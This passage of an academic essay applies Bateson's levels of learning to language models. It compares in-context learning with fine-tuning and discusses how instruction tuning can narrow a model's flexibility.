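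Chat prompts contain signals that fit this description almost perfectly. Special tokens mark where the user's turn begins and where the model's reply should start. These tokens contain no information about films or capitals, but they lead a tuned model to respond to the text as a request instead of continuing it.

An instruction such as "Label each film review positive or negative" is best seen as a message that also serves as a marker. Like a marker, it classifies the situation and rules out most other continuations, but it also has content, which an air-raid siren lacks. A siren works only for people who have already learned what it stands for, whereas anyone can write an instruction for a task that is new to every model.

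How much an instruction matters as a context marker depends on what else is in the prompt. When de Wynter replaced the words of the instructions with random ones, accuracy started much lower, but with enough examples it came close to what the real instructions achieved. Demonstrations can therefore provide the same information as a marker, though more slowly, and a model can learn to rely on one at the expense of the other. The T5 model trained on definitions gained little from extra demonstrations, and the one trained on demonstrations made poor use of definitions, although both had practised the same tasks. The two models had learned to find the context in different places, which counts as Learning II on the broad reading.

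### Narrowing as a badly chosen habit

A loss of flexibility can be compatible with Learning II, because Learning II covers wrong expectations that slow learning as well as learning to learn, and any habit involves some rigidity.

Bateson added a condition that helps separate useful rigidity from the harmful kind. A habit should contain only what is generally or repeatedly true, because it would be an error to turn the unique features of one problem into premises for all problems. "A question calls for an answer" is true in nearly every chat, so a model loses little by assuming it. But whether a survey respondent trusts strangers, or which side of a dispute a user wants defended, changes from one prompt to the next. A model with a fixed answer to such questions has made a habit of something it should have taken from the prompt each time.

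This kind of narrowing is Learning II with a bad result. If the cause is uniform overconfidence, or noise that has degraded the model's knowledge, it is not Learning II. Most published measurements cannot distinguish these causes because they report one average score for each model rather than a learning curve.

How long such a habit lasts may depend on the method that produced it. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply the answers, so they can break any habit by including examples that contradict it. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own outputs. If it never produces a certain kind of answer, no reward can make that answer more likely. Bateson described the same problem in people, whose behaviour hides the evidence against their assumptions. Narrowing that arises in reinforcement learning may therefore take longer to undo, which would be worth testing.

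### Weight updates as slower Learning I

The most serious objection is that fine-tuning and in-context learning are the same kind of process at different speeds. Definitions of in-context learning have become broad enough to allow this view. *Nested Learning* (2025) uses the term for any ability of a model to adapt to and learn from a given context, whatever its architecture or training objective. If a training set counts as a context, weight updates are in-context learning too. From a Bayesian standpoint, training data and demonstrations are both evidence. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* calls the boundary between the two kinds of learning artificial, because animals' brains change on timescales that range continuously from milliseconds to a lifetime.

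One response is that in-context learning and fine-tuning generalise differently. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. Some of the facts named an invented celebrity and then described them, for example as the director of a particular film. With the facts in its prompt, the model could nearly always pick the right name for a description. After fine-tuning it almost never could, because it chose names it had been trained to produce. In-context learning also did better on syllogisms with nonsense words, such as inferring that all troffs are yomps from the premises that all troffs are glons and all glons are yomps.

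Fine-tuning still had some success on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure of related knowledge. When Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt and added these inferences to the training data, fine-tuning matched in-context learning and sometimes did better.

Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, found another contrast, using small transformers that sorted items into two categories. A network that could learn only by changing its weights did best when examples of the two categories were mixed. If it saw all of one category first, it forgot that category while learning the other. A network already trained on many sorting tasks could learn a new one from its prompt, and it did best when the examples came in blocks, one category at a time. Russin and colleagues had deliberately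 trained this network on tasks with simple rules and blocked examples. Its better performance with blocks is therefore an example of Learning II, because it learned best under the conditions its earlier training had prepared it for.

These experiments show that fine-tuning is more than in-context learning slowed down. They don't show that it belongs to a higher level, because two quite different mechanisms could both be doing Learning I. The better answer to the objection concerns what the evidence is about. Let F be the fine-tuning data, D the demonstrations in a later prompt, t the task in that prompt and θ the general character of the tasks that prompts contain. If F comes from other tasks, then

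p(t | F, D) ∝ p(D | t) · Σ p(t | θ) · p(θ | F)

where the sum runs over the possible values of θ. The demonstrations bear on t directly. The fine-tuning data bear on it only through θ, much as earlier bags of marbles bear on a new bag only through what they show about bags in general. The levels in this formula come from its structure, and nothing in it refers to speed.

The formula also shows when the objection is right. If a model is fine-tuned on ten thousand reviews by the strict labeller and then given prompts from the same labeller, the reviews are evidence about t itself. Storing them in the weights is Learning I, however long it takes. Learning II may occur as a by-product, if the model also becomes stricter about restaurants.

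Russin and colleagues give another reason why the mix of training prompts should matter. When a network uses the information in its prompt to answer correctly, its error is small, so its weights hardly change. If a prompt contains no demonstrations, the network can reduce its error only by storing something about the task in its weights. This may help explain why a small share of few-shot prompts was enough to protect T5's use of demonstrations.

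Language models show Learning II even if all weight change counts as Learning I. According to *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks*, models more readily absorb text that is, or seems to be, broadly useful, such as true statements or text from authoritative sources. In the experiments, a tag in front of a definition indicated whether it agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training data. Definitions tagged as reliable had more influence on the model's later answers. The tag is what Bateson calls a context marker, but it affects what goes into the weights. This is Learning II because earlier training has changed what the model learns from later training.

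### What the model could already do

Another objection is that the Learning II happened during pretraining. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) proved that if pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can pick up one of those tasks from a limited number of demonstrations. In that setting, in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". Identifying a task within an existing set can reasonably be called Learning I. But the result suggests that pretraining built the set, and that fine-tuning only changes the probabilities of the tasks in it.

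Pretraining is probably the larger change, since a network with random weights cannot use demonstrations and a pretrained one can. That doesn't mean later changes belong to a lower level. The people who memorised Hull's nonsense syllables already had years of practice at memorising and firm ideas about what psychologists wanted. Bateson pointed out that they all had previous Learning II, and they still improved from session to session. The objection is stronger against the strict reading, because shifting probability among existing alternatives neither adds nor removes any.

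Coda-Forno and colleagues showed experimentally that models can also learn to learn within a single prompt, which they call meta-in-context learning. Bateson's levels describe what changes in the learner's behaviour, and both Learning I and Learning II can happen in either the prompt or the weights.

The comparison with von Neumann's player also applies to meta-in-context learning. A fixed network that improves across tasks might simply be running a larger calculation, one that covers kinds of task as well as individual tasks. Bateson allowed the player to handle information of many levels, as long as the number was finite, and still counted this as zero learning. But as before, if the tasks in the prompt recur as tasks of one kind, and the model treats them that way, it makes sense to describe its improvement as learning.

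### Who corrects the error

In fine-tuning, developers choose the tasks, and an algorithm outside the network computes the error and adjusts the weights. It could therefore seem that the trainer, not the model, does the learning. The porpoise Hou also had trainers, but she produced the new behaviours herself, and the change took place inside her.

Bateson defined the boundaries of a learner loosely. He thought that all adaptive change depends on feedback, which can come from natural selection or from the reinforcement of individuals, and that species and societies can adapt, just as animals can. On this view, the learner in fine-tuning is the network together with the algorithm that adjusts it. The learner could also include the developers, who are part of a feedback loop when they notice that a model ignores demonstrations and put more of them in the next training mixture.

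The objection calls for more careful wording. A tuned model with fixed weights is no longer going through the Learning II that shaped it, but it has the results, as an adult has a character. Bateson treated words such as "fatalistic" and "dependent" as names for the results of past Learning II, and said that a precise definition would describe the kind of experience that could have produced them. "Stubborn about labels" would be a similar description of Flan-PaLM, and the experience that produced this trait is its training data.

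Learning II does not require anyone to intend the result. The developers of instruction-tuned models wanted better answers to requests, and their loss function did not measure how the models would handle flipped labels. The young spies in Bateson's 1942 example also picked up expectations that nobody had planned.

### Repair as replacement

Symbol tuning and Spectrum Tuning restore some of the flexibility that earlier training removed, but neither is Learning III, because Bateson distinguished replacing an expectation from getting better at replacing expectations. Symbol tuning replaces the expectation that labels are meaningful with the expectation that they are arbitrary. The smallest model got worse at tasks with natural labels, which shows how complete such a replacement can be. Spectrum Tuning, in its standard form, starts from the base model, so it mostly prevents the unwanted habit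 rather than replacing it.

Fast recovery is not Learning III either. Sheikh's model regained its habit of reasoning to the end after five updates, but it was returning to something it had done before. A model would show Learning III if each new replacement of a habit took fewer updates than the last. To test this, an experimenter could train a model to expect ordinary labels, then arbitrary ones, then labels that depend on the length of the text, and so on through a long series, and record how many updates each change took. Each habit would have to be new to the model, to rule out recovery.

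There is reason to expect the opposite result, because neural networks can suffer from loss of plasticity, in which earlier training makes later training less effective. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that this is less of a problem in large pretrained models, since otherwise their long series of training stages would not work. Standard techniques such as penalising large weights also reduce it. But models that keep their ability to change may not get better at changing, and the published results on these methods do not include a series long enough to show that they do.

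The change could in principle happen inside a prompt. If adapting to one kind of rule and then another is Learning II, then training that made a model quicker to drop each kind of rule would be a candidate for Learning III. Neither MetaICL nor the training of Rød and colleagues' small networks could have produced this, because each training prompt contained a single task. Training prompts would have to switch repeatedly between kinds of rule without warning, and the test would have to use kinds absent from training.
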